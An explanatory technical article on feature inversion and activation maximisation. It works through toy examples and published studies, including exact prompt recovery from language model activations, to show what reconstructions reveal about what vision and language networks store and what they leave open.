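# Feature inversion and activation maximisation: what they can and cannot tell about what a neural network stores

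## What are feature inversion and activation maximisation, and what could "stored" mean?

Feature inversion and activation maximisation are techniques for inspecting a trained neural network by constructing inputs for it. Feature inversion searches for an input that causes the same internal activity in the network as a given input, such as a photograph, did. Activation maximisation searches for an input that makes one part of the network respond as strongly as possible. The result is usually a picture, or text if the network works on language, and readers often take it to show what the network has learned or "stored".

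Researchers developed both techniques mainly on networks that process images, and they still use activation maximisation on these networks. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proposes a new version of it for the internal units of vision models. *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026) applies it to a network that sorts pathology images by tissue and cancer type, and warns against reading the pictures it produces as "faithful reconstructions of internal decision mechanisms". How to read them instead depends on how such a network works and on what "stored" means.

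### How a classifier gets from pixels to a score

An image classifier takes an image, represented as numbers, and returns one score for each class on a fixed list. Most of the examples in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) use a classifier called CaffeNet. It takes images of 227 by 227 pixels with three colour values per pixel, about 155,000 numbers in all. It returns 1000 scores, one for each class in the standard version of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

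An image classifier turns pixels into scores through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new set of numbers from those of the layer before it. A unit is a part of the network whose response is a single number, called its activation. The simplest unit is a neuron, which multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant and, in many classifiers, replaces a negative total with zero. A unit can also be a channel, which is a group of neurons that apply the same weights at different places in the image, or a direction, which is a fixed weighted sum of a layer's activations. A layer's code for an input is the set of all its activations for that input. One late layer of CaffeNet has 4096 neurons, so its code for any photograph is a list of 4096 numbers. A feature is a property of the input, such as a curved edge or a patch of fur, that some unit or combination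 of units responds to.

The last layer has one unit per class, and the activations of these units are called logits. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, describes the logits as the evidence for each class. A final step called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

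Training sets the weights. For each weight, the training algorithm calculates how fast the classifier's error would change if that weight increased slightly. Together, these rates of change are called the gradient. The algorithm then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over many labelled images. After training, the weights stay fixed but the activations change with the input, so photographs of a dog and a bus produce different codes even though they pass through the same weights.

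The gradient has a second use once training is over. With the weights held still, the same kind of calculation gives the rate at which an activation rises as each pixel value rises. Moving every pixel value a short way in that direction produces an image with a higher activation, and the step can then start again from the new image. Nguyen and colleagues write it as

x_{t+1} = x_t + ε · ∂a(x_t)/∂x_t

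where x_t is the image after *t* steps, a(x_t) is the activation in question and ε is a small number that sets the size of the step. Training adjusts the weights to suit the images; here the image changes to suit the weights.

### Two searches with different starting points

Let Φ(x) stand for the code that a chosen layer produces for an image x, and let Φ₀ be the code that one particular photograph produced. Feature inversion searches for the image whose code lies closest to Φ₀:

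x* = argmin over x of ‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖²

The expression on the right subtracts one code from the other unit by unit, squares the differences and adds them up. Activation maximisation has no target code. It takes a chosen unit *i*, with activation a_i(x), and searches for

x* = argmax over x of a_i(x)

Both searches tend to yield unrecognisable images on their own, so researchers usually add a prior, which is a constraint or a learned model that favours inputs of a certain kind. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, run both searches with one algorithm and change little more than the quantity to optimise.

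The two methods start from different things, though, and this limits what each result can be about. Inversion starts from a particular input, so its result concerns how one layer encodes one photograph. A different photograph gives a different result. Activation maximisation starts from a particular unit and needs no photograph, so its result concerns the unit. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) similarly say that inversion reveals what information a layer's code holds about one specific image, while maximisation reveals what a neuron has learned to respond to.

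Erhan, Bengio and colleagues named activation maximisation in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009). They worked with small networks trained on 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits and 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images. During the search, they kept the overall magnitude of the input values constant, since otherwise a unit's activation might rise simply because those values were larger. They reasoned that the pattern with the highest activation could be "a good first-order representation of what a unit is doing". To their surprise, most of nine random starting images led to roughly the same pattern for a given unit. An alternative is to find the real photographs that activate a unit most, but these can be ambiguous. The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues gives the example of a unit that responds to a picture of a bird on a branch, where we can't tell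 from the picture whether the unit is responding to the bird or the branch.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, extended the method to a classifier trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. They maximised the logit of a class to produce what is called a class image. They chose logits over probabilities because a search can raise the probability of "dog" merely by lowering the scores of the other classes. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) then inverted such networks in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, although related searches on early neural networks are much older. They explicitly wanted to know what information a code preserves, rather than how the network arrives at its output.

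Simonyan and colleagues introduced saliency maps in the same paper as their class images, using the same gradient for another purpose. A saliency map is made by computing the gradient of one class's logit once, for one photograph, and displaying its size at each pixel. The bright areas mark the pixels where a slight change would move the logit the most. The map helps to explain a single decision about a single photograph, but Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, that it does not reveal how the network represents the pixels in its activations or uses them across layers. Inversion is used to study a layer and maximisation to study a unit, and neither is meant to explain why the classifier gave a particular photograph its label.

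### What "the network stores grass" could mean

Suppose someone trains a classifier to recognise dogs, and the dogs stand on grass in most of the training photographs. Does the network store grass along with dogs? This question could mean at least three things.

On one reading of "stored", a layer's code stores information about grass if some procedure can recover, from the code alone, whether there was grass in the photograph. *Readout Representation* (2025) defines representation this way, so that features represent whatever can be recovered from them, regardless of what caused those features. Feature inversion addresses this sense of "stored".

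"Stored" may also mean that grass activates some unit more than any other kind of input does. Activation maximisation addresses this meaning, but naming what the unit responds to still takes interpretation. *Feature Visualization* describes a unit whose maximising image resembles the top of a dog's head, but further images and real photographs suggested that the unit responds to the texture of fur. One of the photographs that activated it showed a spoon of similar colour and texture.

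The output may also depend on the grass in a photograph of a dog. If so, the dog logit falls when the dog is cut out and pasted onto sand. Testing this requires an intervention, which means changing the input or an internal activation and measuring the effect on the output.

Tiny made-up networks show how much these meanings of "stored" can differ. Let *d*, *g* and *c* be numbers between 0 and 1 for how much dog, grass and green carpet a picture contains, and let activations go below zero for simplicity.

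| Units in the layer | Dog logit | Does the code carry grass? | Does a unit respond most to grass? | Does the logit depend on grass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ = 2d − g; u₂ = d − g | u₁ − u₂ | Yes: g = u₁ − 2u₂ | No: both peak on a dog without grass | No: the logit equals d |
| u₁ = d; u₂ = max(g, c) | u₁ | No: carpet gives the same code | Yes, though equally to carpet | No: u₂ has no weight |
| u₁ = max(d, g/2) | u₁ | No, wherever a dog is in full view | No: it peaks on a dog, with or without grass | Yes: an empty lawn scores 1/2, bare sand 0 |

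In the top row, inversion could recover the grass exactly, but grass has no effect on the score. The bottom row is more troubling for anyone checking a classifier. A dog on grass and a dog on sand both give the code 1, so inverting that code cannot recover the grass. An image that maximises the unit must contain a dog but need not contain grass. Yet the classifier gives an empty lawn half the score it gives a dog.

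The readings are not fully independent. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) points out that a network adds no new information as an input moves forward through its layers. An output therefore cannot depend on a feature that has left no trace in a layer through which everything must pass. In the bottom row, the trace is there but shows only when the dog is small or missing. A trace in a layer does not imply that the output depends on the feature, since later layers may ignore much of what that layer carries.

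*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives an arithmetical example of ignored information. A network receives three whole numbers *i*, *j* and *k*, and its three hidden units compute *i* + *j*, *i* + *j* + *k*, and *k*. The output gives weight 1 to the middle unit and 0 to the others, so deleting the unit for *k* changes nothing, even though that unit encodes *k* perfectly. The output still depends on *k*, but through the middle unit. Likewise, a dog logit could depend on grass through units other than the one whose maximising image shows a lawn, so evidence that the output depends on a feature is not evidence that it depends on a given unit.

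Real classifiers carry a lot of information that they don't need for assigning labels. *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (Dosovitskiy and Brox, 2015) reconstructed the colours and rough contours of an image even from the predicted class probabilities. But layers do lose detail. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) measured how much of the variation in each layer's input a simple decoder can recover from that layer's output in nine ImageNet classifiers. In seven of the nine, among layers whose filters cover more than one position, the share fell from nearly all in the first layer to between 10% and 40% in the last.

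There is also good evidence that classifiers depend on backgrounds. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, including dogs, and pasted the objects onto new backgrounds. Five classifiers trained on ImageNet were 6 to 14 percentage points less accurate with backgrounds from a random class than with backgrounds from other photographs of the same class. In *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) built a test set of about 152,000 generated images for almost exactly the dog-and-grass problem. Classifiers learn dog breeds from pictures in which certain breeds appear with certain backgrounds, and then mislabel dogs that appear in front of another breed's usual background.

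Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, distinguish what a code carries from what the output uses. Their classifier had to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and 95% of the training pictures showed the bird against the matching background, water or land. Its accuracy was 73.8% on the combination of bird and background where it did worst. When a plain grey background replaced the scenery, the corresponding figure was 93.7%, so the network had learned to recognise the birds and the scenery was misleading it. They then froze every layer except the last and retrained that one on a small set with birds and backgrounds evenly mixed. Accuracy on the worst combination rose from about 75% to about 93%.

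The frozen layers give every photograph the same code before and after this retraining. Inverting those codes would therefore produce the same images for both classifiers, even though one relies on the background far more than the other. Activation maximisation on any unit below the last layer would also give identical results for the two classifiers. Only an image computed from the logits or the class probabilities, such as a class image, could show the difference.

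## How does feature inversion rebuild an input from a layer's activations?

Many different images can produce the same or nearly the same activations in a layer, so the activations seldom determine which image produced them. An inversion method therefore has to choose among the images that fit. Researchers have used gradient descent to search for a matching image, trained a second network to turn activations into images, and sampled from a generative model that takes the activations as input.

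As an example of this choice, suppose a layer keeps only the sum of two pixels. The images (7, 3), (5, 5), (8, 2) and (3, 7) then all have the code 10, which determines the sum of the pixels but not their difference. Suppose also that only two of the images with this code, (7, 3) and (3, 7), occur among real images, and that they occur equally often.

### Searching for an image that matches

A search starts from random noise and follows the gradient to reduce the mismatch between the current code and the target code step by step. For the two-pixel layer, the mismatch is (x₁ + x₂ − 10)². Its gradient is the same for both pixels, so every step changes both by the same amount and keeps the difference between them constant. A search that starts at (1, 3) ends at (4, 6), and one that starts at (6, 0) ends at (8, 2). Both results match the target code perfectly, but the difference between the two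 pixels in each result comes from the starting noise.

A prior gives the search a rule for choosing among images with the same code, so the result is no longer an accident. If the rule is to choose the image with the smallest sum of squared pixel values, the search returns (5, 5), whose sum of squares is 50, compared with 58 for (7, 3) and 68 for (8, 2). If the prior is weighted too heavily, the result no longer matches the target code. For example, minimising (x₁ + x₂ − 10)² + ½(x₁² + x₂²) gives (4, 4), whose code is 8 instead of 10.

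Mahendran and Vedaldi used two such penalties for photographs, one on the size of pixel values and one on roughness. The full objective in their 2016 paper is

x* = argmin over x of R_size(x) + R_rough(x) + C · E_τ[ ‖Φ(shift(x, τ)) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² ]

The last term measures the mismatch between codes. Dividing by ‖Φ₀‖² puts layers with large and small activations on a common scale, and the constant C sets the weight of this term relative to the penalties.

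The size penalty is

R_size(x) = 1/(H·W·B^α) · Σ over pixels p of ‖x_p‖^α

where H and W are the height and width of the image and x_p holds the three colour values at pixel p, measured from an average of zero. B is the typical magnitude of a pixel, which they set to 80. They set α to 6, so a pixel of twice the typical magnitude costs 64 times as much as a typical one. They also forbade any magnitude above 160.

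The roughness penalty compares each pixel with its neighbours to the right and below:

R_rough(x) = 1/(H·W·V^β) · Σ over pixels and colours of [(x_right − x)² + (x_below − x)²]^(β/2)

V is the typical size of a change between neighbouring pixels, about 12. With β = 1, the results contained small bright spikes. Mahendran and Vedaldi chose β = 2, which removed the spikes but made the images blurrier.

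E_τ is an average over small random shifts τ of the image. In practice, each step of the search uses one random shift. The shifts counteract the coarse sampling in a network's early layers and make the result crisper. The search ran for 300 steps with shifts and 50 without.

Searches of this kind are still used. In *Implicit Inversion Turns CLIP into a Decoder*, D'Orazio and colleagues reconstruct images using only CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. Their method also needs additional constraints, including one that keeps the result's statistics close to those of natural images.

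### Training a decoder

Dosovitskiy and Brox replaced the search with a second network, called a decoder. They passed ImageNet photographs through CaffeNet, which is almost identical to the earlier classifier AlexNet, and recorded the activations at one layer. They then trained the decoder to predict each photograph from those activations, keeping CaffeNet's weights fixed. They trained a separate decoder for each layer they studied. A trained decoder took about 5 milliseconds per image, compared with about 6 seconds for Mahendran and Vedaldi's search, and needed no gradients from CaffeNet.

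The decoder's training minimised the squared error between the predicted and actual pixels. The best possible prediction under that rule is the average of all the images that share the code, weighted by how common they are:

f(Φ₀) = E[x | Φ(x) = Φ₀]

In the two-pixel case, a decoder that outputs (5, 5) is wrong by 2 at each pixel, so its squared error is always 8. If it outputs (7, 3), its error is 0 half the time and 32 the other half, which averages 16. Training therefore leads it to output (5, 5), an image that never occurs.

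The search with the size penalty also returned (5, 5), but for a different reason. If (7, 3) were nine times as common as (3, 7) in the training data, the decoder would return (6.6, 3.4), while the search would still return (5, 5). A decoder's prior comes from its training images rather than from an explicit penalty.

When the inputs are photographs, this averaging blurs the reconstructions. In *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016), Dosovitskiy and Brox attributed the over-smoothed results of their earlier decoders to this averaging. The blur is informative because it appears where the images that share a code differ from each other. Details stay sharp where the decoder can infer them confidently from the code.

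Some of that inference draws on the training images. Dosovitskiy and Brox also inverted three older, hand-designed image descriptions, HOG, SIFT and LBP, computed from greyscale copies of the photographs. These codes contained no colour, yet the decoders produced colour pictures and often coloured sky, sea, grass and trees correctly. Some people came out grey, and the colours were occasionally wrong. The decoders must have learned the colours, such as the green of grass, from the training photographs.

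CaffeNet's codes carry colour information. Dosovitskiy and Brox made green and blue versions of a photograph of a red apple and found that a decoder could recover the colour precisely from the 1000 logits. A decoder relying only on the usual colour of apples would not have produced a blue one. The quality of the reconstruction depended little on the five highest logits and much more on the other 995.

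### Sampling from a generative model

A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from images. It starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, producing a new image that resembles those it was trained on. If it has also learned to use a code, it can produce images that plausibly fit the code it is given. For the two-pixel layer, an ideal model would return (7, 3) half the time and (3, 7) the other half. Each answer is sharp and realistic, but half of them have both pixels wrong, with no blur to show that the pixels are uncertain.

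In *FeatInv*, Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025) built such a system from an existing diffusion model. They kept the model frozen and attached trainable copies of some of its parts, an arrangement called a ControlNet. The copies receive the code and add their outputs to those of the frozen originals. The connections start at zero, so the model initially behaves as before, and training on ImageNet gradually makes its images match the code.

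They inverted ResNet50, an older convolutional network, and two newer classifiers, ConvNeXt and SwinV2. For each, they used the last code that records where things are in the image. In ResNet50 this is a 7-by-7 grid with 2048 activations at each position. They reconstructed 10,000 photographs, passed the reconstructions back through the classifier, and compared the new codes with the originals by cosine similarity, which is 1 for codes that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. They also counted how often the classifier's top-ranked label stayed the same.

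| Classifier | Cosine similarity of the codes | Same first label after reconstruction | Correct first label for images made from the class name alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.40 | 63% | 68% |
| ConvNeXt | 0.61 | 76% | 71% |
| SwinV2 | 0.57 | 81% | 72% |

The reconstructions look very good. Those from ConvNeXt and SwinV2 resemble the originals in content, layout, colour and much fine detail, while those from ResNet50 usually get the layout right but are less accurate in colour and texture. However, their codes match the target codes only moderately. For two codes of equal magnitude, a cosine similarity of 0.61 means that the squared difference between them is 78% of the squared magnitude of each.

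A matching label doesn't show that a reconstruction resembles the original, because a generator can produce the right label by drawing a typical member of the class. The last column of the table gives results for a baseline in which the diffusion model received a class name but no code. ResNet50 recognised the intended class in 68% of those images, compared with 63% agreement for reconstructions from its own codes. The two percentages measure slightly different things, since the first compares labels with the intended class and the second compares them with the label ResNet50 gave the original image.

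When Neukirch and colleagues also averaged each code over all its positions before inverting it, the share of reconstructions that kept their original label fell to between 18% and 23%. These classifiers compute their logits from the same kind of average, so the averaged code still contained everything needed for the label, and the inversion failed to recover it. A poor reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a code lacks something.

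Perera, Merlos and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning Source and Velocity*, estimate what the code doesn't determine about the image before generating one. One network predicts the average of the images that fit the code. Another predicts how those images vary around the average, including which values vary together. A generative model then takes a random sample from a distribution with that average and variation, and turns it into a realistic image, using the code as an additional input.

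In the two-pixel case, the average is (5, 5). Each pixel has a variance of 4, and their covariance is −4 because one is always as far above 5 as the other is below it. Random draws with these properties all sum to 10 and differ only in how they divide that total between the pixels. If the system ignored the covariance, it could start from (7, 7), which has the wrong code because it sums to 14. On photographs, the predicted variation also shows where the code leaves the image uncertain and a generator has to invent detail.

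### What early, middle and late layers look like

Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted every layer of AlexNet for a photograph of a red fox. AlexNet has five convolutional layers, in which each neuron depends on a limited patch of the image, followed by three fully connected layers, in which each neuron receives every activation from the layer before. The search recovered the photograph almost exactly from the first few layers. Reconstructions from the remaining convolutional layers still showed that particular fox but became increasingly fuzzy. Reconstructions from the fully connected layers showed a jumble of fox parts, similar to those in the photograph but not identical. Even the logits preserved some details of the photograph.

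They also inverted parts of a code separately. In CaffeNet, the channels of the early layers form two groups. Reconstructions from one group mainly showed colour, and those from the other mainly showed sharp edges and brightness, although nobody designed the groups to specialise this way.

Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoders recovered the colours and approximate positions of large objects from the late layers, both of which the search had lost. Their error still roughly doubled between the last convolutional layer and the first fully connected one, and the pictures became blurry. The decoder is more reliable evidence on this point, because it could not have placed objects correctly in unfamiliar photographs unless the code contained information about their positions. The search probably lost colour and position because it only matches the code approximately, and they may affect the code too little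 for an approximate match to preserve them.

Detail is also lost with depth in vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information across them at each layer. Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion*, trained inverse networks for four of these transformers. In the two they studied most closely, a classifier and an object detector, the codes changed gradually from layer to layer. The two networks differed in how well they preserved shapes and fine detail, and in how they responded to altered colours.

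*Generation as Reverse Encoding* (2026) illustrates the trend by looking up the ImageNet photographs with the most similar codes, rather than by reconstructing images. In shallow layers, the matches shared colour and texture, while in deep layers they were more often of the same class. The paper's generator works backwards through a network in stages. It samples at each stage because many codes in a shallower layer lead to the same deeper one. It uses a decoder with a single fixed output only at a shallow layer that still holds the image's detail.

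### Comparing encoders by their reconstructions

An encoder is a network whose codes serve as input to other systems, such as a language model that answers questions about pictures. In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) used inversion to compare encoders. Their decoder, which they call a reconstructor, has four transformer blocks followed by layers that enlarge the result to full size. They trained one reconstructor per encoder on 115,000 photographs from the COCO collection, again with squared error on the pixels. They passed each original photograph and its reconstruction through a separate network, either CLIP or SigLIP2, and scored the reconstruction by the cosine similarity between the two outputs.

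Allakhverdov and colleagues mainly compared SigLIP and SigLIP2, which have the same architecture and about 93 million weights each. SigLIP was trained only to match pictures with captions. SigLIP2 was also trained to write captions, predict hidden parts of its input and produce consistent outputs for different views of a picture. SigLIP2's codes gave better reconstructions at all four image sizes tested, from 224 by 224 to 512 by 512 pixels, whether CLIP or SigLIP2 was used to score them. The researchers tested the difference in two ways on 1000 samples for each image size and scoring model. The largest p-value was 0.0002, for images of 384 by 384 pixels scored with SigLIP2.

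Such values rule out chance, but they do not measure the size of the difference. The judges' scores also depend largely on what a picture depicts, so a reconstruction could score well and still get small details wrong. Using SigLIP2 to judge codes from its own family might have favoured SigLIP2, so it is important that CLIP's scores agreed. The cause of the difference is less certain because the two models differed in training data as well as training tasks. SigLIP learned from English captions, and SigLIP2 learned from a multilingual collection.

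Allakhverdov and colleagues extended the comparison to other encoders, including several versions of CLIP, DINOv2, InternViT and SAM, which was trained to outline objects. Encoders that accept larger images tended to give better reconstructions, and so did encoders trained on tasks centred on the image itself. These two influences are hard to separate in the ranking. SAM takes images of 1024 by 1024 pixels and returns a code of about 3.1 million numbers, while a CLIP encoder for images of 224 by 224 pixels returns about 150,000. The conference version, *Feature Inversion as a Lens on Vision Encoders*, also treats ease of reconstruction as a proxy for retained information. Ease of reconstruction does not show whether another system uses that information.

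Their colour experiments are better evidence that a particular feature of a reconstruction comes from the code. They calculated SigLIP2's codes for 1024 photographs and for copies with red and blue swapped, and found a single rotation or reflection that approximately mapped the first set of codes onto the second. When they applied it to the code of a new photograph, the reconstructor produced a picture with red and blue swapped. The reconstructor had never been trained on such altered pictures, so its training would have favoured ordinary colours.

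### Telling the code's contribution from the prior's

A detail in a reconstruction can come from the prior, as when grass is reconstructed in green from codes that contain no colour information. Several checks can detect this, but each can miss something another would catch.

One check is to reconstruct the same code several times and compare the results. Mahendran and Vedaldi did this by restarting their search from different noise. For a late convolutional layer of a deeper classifier, VGG-VD-16, four reconstructions of a wading bird had slightly different leg positions. Four reconstructions of an abstract painting shared a texture but had edges and coloured patches in different places. The code evidently does not fix those details. Details that stay the same are harder to interpret, because a prior can also produce the same detail every time. In the two-pixel case, for example, a search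 with the size penalty returns (5, 5) from every starting point.

Researchers therefore need to repeat the inversion with different priors. *Beyond Hierarchical Alignment* (2026), a paper on decoding pictures from brain recordings, inverts its codes with three increasingly strong priors. The first is a direct search over pixels. The second is a search over the weights of an untrained image-generating network, whose structure alone favours certain kinds of image. The third is a diffusion model trained on ImageNet. If a detail appears only with the diffusion model, it may well have come from ImageNet. In the two-pixel case, replacing the size penalty with a generative model would change the answer from (5, 5) to (7, 3) or (3, 7), which shows that the code did not determine the difference between the two pixels.

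Priors also vary in strength, and the most recognisable picture may not be the one whose activations match best. In their 2014 paper, Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted AlexNet's logits for 100 photographs, using roughness penalties of different strengths. They measured the remaining error as a percentage of the average distance between the codes of two different photographs. The weakest penalty left an error of 5.3%, and one a hundred times stronger left 8.5%. They still preferred the stronger penalty for late layers, because results with a very weak one barely resembled natural images. In a small study for the 2016 paper, 13 people found pictures made with some penalty easier to understand than those made with none, and a strong penalty helped most for very deep layers.

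Re-encoding the result means passing it through the network again and comparing its code with the target. Mahendran and Vedaldi could keep the error between 10% and 20% in every layer of AlexNet if they gave the match enough weight. When they chose a suitable weight for each layer, AlexNet also gave more than 80% of the reconstructions the same label as the original in most cases. Re-encoding can detect an invented detail only if the detail changes the code. In the two-pixel example, it would rule out (4, 4), whose code is 8 instead of 10, but not (5, 5), (7, 3) or (3, 7), whose codes are all 10.

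## What does a successful reconstruction prove about what a network stores?

If a reconstruction passes all of these checks and its details match the original photograph, the layer's code carries those details. That does not prove that training put them there or that the network's output depends on them.

### Defining representation by recovery

*Readout Representation* defines representation by recovery alone. Given a code h and any procedure π that extracts something from a code, h represents s exactly when π(h) = s. This definition accounts well for errors, which are hard to explain if a code represents whatever input caused it. When someone mistakes a rope for a snake, the rope causes the brain activity, but the activity represents a snake because the person's report extracts "snake" from it.

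Under this definition, many codes can represent the same input, including codes that no input produces. To find out how far such codes can be from the original code, the researchers tested 64 ImageNet photographs on three kinds of vision model (CLIP, DINOv2 and VGG19, an older convolutional classifier) and 64 passages of web text on three families of language model (BERT, GPT-2 and OPT). They computed the code of each input, added random noise to every activation, and searched for an input whose code matched the noisy one.

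They measured the noise by correlation distance, which is 1 minus the correlation between the original code and the noisy one. A distance of 0 means that the two codes rise and fall together, and a distance of 1 means that they are unrelated. For noise with variance σ², the distance is approximately

c ≈ 1 − 1/√(1 + σ²/Var(h))

where Var(h) is the variance of the activations in the original code. At a distance of 0.7, the noise therefore has about ten times the variance of the code. Even so, searches from the lower and middle layers of VGG19 recovered the photographs to within a correlation distance of 0.1, measured on the pixels. Other models gave mixed results. Text was recoverable almost perfectly from the lower layers of BERT and one version of OPT at similar noise levels, but not from GPT-2. Searches with CLIP often returned a plain field of one colour.

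Recovery from so much noise is possible because the codes are redundant. If 100 units all hold the brightness of the same pixel, and each receives independent noise with ten times the variance of the brightness, averaging the units reduces the noise variance to a tenth of the brightness variance.

The definition is weak because it lets anyone or anything extract the information, and doesn't require a later layer to do so. In the rope example, the procedure is the person's own report. In the experiments, it is a 10,000-step search that the researchers ran and that VGG19 never performs. By this definition, the code of the earlier made-up network with units u₁ = 2d − g and u₂ = d − g (*d* for dog, *g* for grass) represents grass, although the dog logit, u₁ − u₂, does not depend on grass.

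### Recovering text exactly

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a code at each position. In decoder-only transformers, the type of network behind most chatbots, this code depends only on the token at that position and the tokens before it. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that these codes lose no information about those tokens, even though many of the model's internal operations can give the same result for different inputs.

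By the theorem, the mapping from prompts to the code at the last position is injective with probability 1, meaning that different prompts always give different codes. The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. The network's operations must be analytic, a strong form of smoothness that common activation functions such as GELU satisfy. The initial weights must come from a continuous random distribution, and training must consist of a finite number of gradient steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

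The proof starts with two different prompts, s and s′, and treats the squared distance between their codes as a function of the weights θ:

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

Because the network is analytic, this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first possibility by constructing one set of weights that gives the two prompts different codes. Randomly drawn weights therefore have probability zero of giving both prompts the same code. For example, if a network with a single weight *w* gave one prompt the code *w* and another the code *w*², the codes would coincide only at *w* = 0 and *w* = 1, and a random draw from a continuous range has probability zero of being either value. There are only finitely many pairs of prompts, so the conclusion holds for all of them at once. It also holds after training, because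 gradient steps cannot map a region of weights with volume into a set with none.

Someone could still build an exception by hand, for instance by giving two tokens identical input weights. The theorem also doesn't account for the rounding that real computers do. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore looked for collisions, meaning different prompts with the same code, in six language models or model families, including GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1. They compared about 5 billion pairs from 100,000 prompts and found none. They then took the ten prompts with the closest codes, added every possible next token to each, compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, and again found none. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) also reports no collisions in Llama 3 and Qwen models, even after rounding the activations to 8 bits.

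The result depends on the input being text. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that transformers are not invertible for arbitrary inputs, such as vectors that don't correspond to any token, because several of their operations are not one-to-one.

Nikolaou and colleagues also give a method, SIPIT, for recovering a prompt exactly from the codes at all its positions. Suppose the vocabulary is a, b and c, and the hidden prompt is "a b". The first code depends only on the first token, so SIPIT runs the model on single tokens until one reproduces that code, which here is a. It then runs the model on a followed by each possible second token until "a b" reproduces the second code. This takes at most six trials. For a prompt of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of about 50,000, the limit is about a million trials, but using gradients to choose promising candidates greatly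 reduces that number. SIPIT recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small without an error, in 28 seconds each on average. The code at the last position alone also determines the prompt, but nobody has an efficient method with a guarantee for recovering it from that code.

Other methods recover less from the same codes. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) inverted GPT-2 Small by adjusting a vector in place of each unknown token and choosing an actual token only at the end. With up to 1000 steps and 2000 candidate tokens per position, they recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly. Doubling the steps and checking up to 10,000 candidates raised this to 97.5%. Most failures involved common words such as "the" and "of", whose input vectors lie close to those of many other tokens. Słowikowski and Majewski compared their method with SIPIT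 on 100 prompts, and SIPIT recovered all of them, so the failures came from the search, not the code.

Re-encoding is also a much stronger check for text than for images. In the two-pixel example, several images had the same code, so a perfect match did not show which one was the original. An injective model gives each prompt a different code, so only the original prompt matches perfectly. In Słowikowski and Majewski's tests, the total mismatch after re-encoding was about ten orders of magnitude smaller for correct recoveries than for incorrect ones.

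### Comparing trained and untrained networks

The theorem that a language model gives every prompt its own code holds even for the random weights the model has before training, when its output is gibberish. Recovering a prompt exactly therefore cannot show what the model learned in training.

A successful reconstruction also does not single out any feature of the prompt. A code that determines the whole text also determines whether the text mentions grass and whether it contains an odd number of commas, and some procedure could extract either answer. Under the definition in *Readout Representation*, the code would represent every property of the prompt if there were no limit on the procedure. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a method fails to find something in such a code, the cause is not missing information. By the same reasoning, a success shows little, because the theorem already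 guaranteed that the information was there.

Untrained vision models also preserve a lot of information, though the theorem does not cover vision models. He, Wang and Hopcroft (2016), in *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation*, replaced the weights of VGG19 with random numbers and inverted its codes by a search without a prior. The reconstructions were better than those from the trained network. After the last convolutional layers, reconstructions from the trained network rarely showed even the contours of a photograph, while those from the untrained network were still good likenesses. For their main comparison, they chose the random weights that best reconstructed one image, but unselected random weights also beat the trained ones.

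*Randomness in Deconvolutional Networks for Visual Representation* (2017) found the same pattern using trained decoders instead of a search. Reconstruction error grew slowly with depth in an untrained VGG network and much faster in a trained one. Learning to classify evidently removes detail, so a sharp reconstruction from a late layer is not evidence that the network has learned anything.

However, the amount a method recovers can be informative. If it recovers different amounts from a trained network and an untrained one with the same architecture, training must be responsible for the difference. Comparing layers can also be informative. For the first layer in each of VGG19's five blocks, *Readout Representation* gives the largest correlation distance at which a search still recovered the photographs accurately. The last column below converts each average into an approximate amount of noise.

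| Location of the noise | Largest correlation distance with accurate recovery | Noise variance relative to the original's |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels, without VGG19 | 0.32 | 1.2 times |
| Layer 1 of 16 | 0.81 | 27 times |
| Layer 3 | 0.78 | 20 times |
| Layer 5 | 0.73 | 13 times |
| Layer 9 | 0.40 | 1.8 times |
| Layer 13 | 0.11 | 0.3 times |

The row for pixels is a control, included because the search's prior, an untrained image-generating network, can remove some noise by itself. The early layers tolerated far more noise than the prior alone could explain, but layer 13 tolerated less than the raw pixels did.

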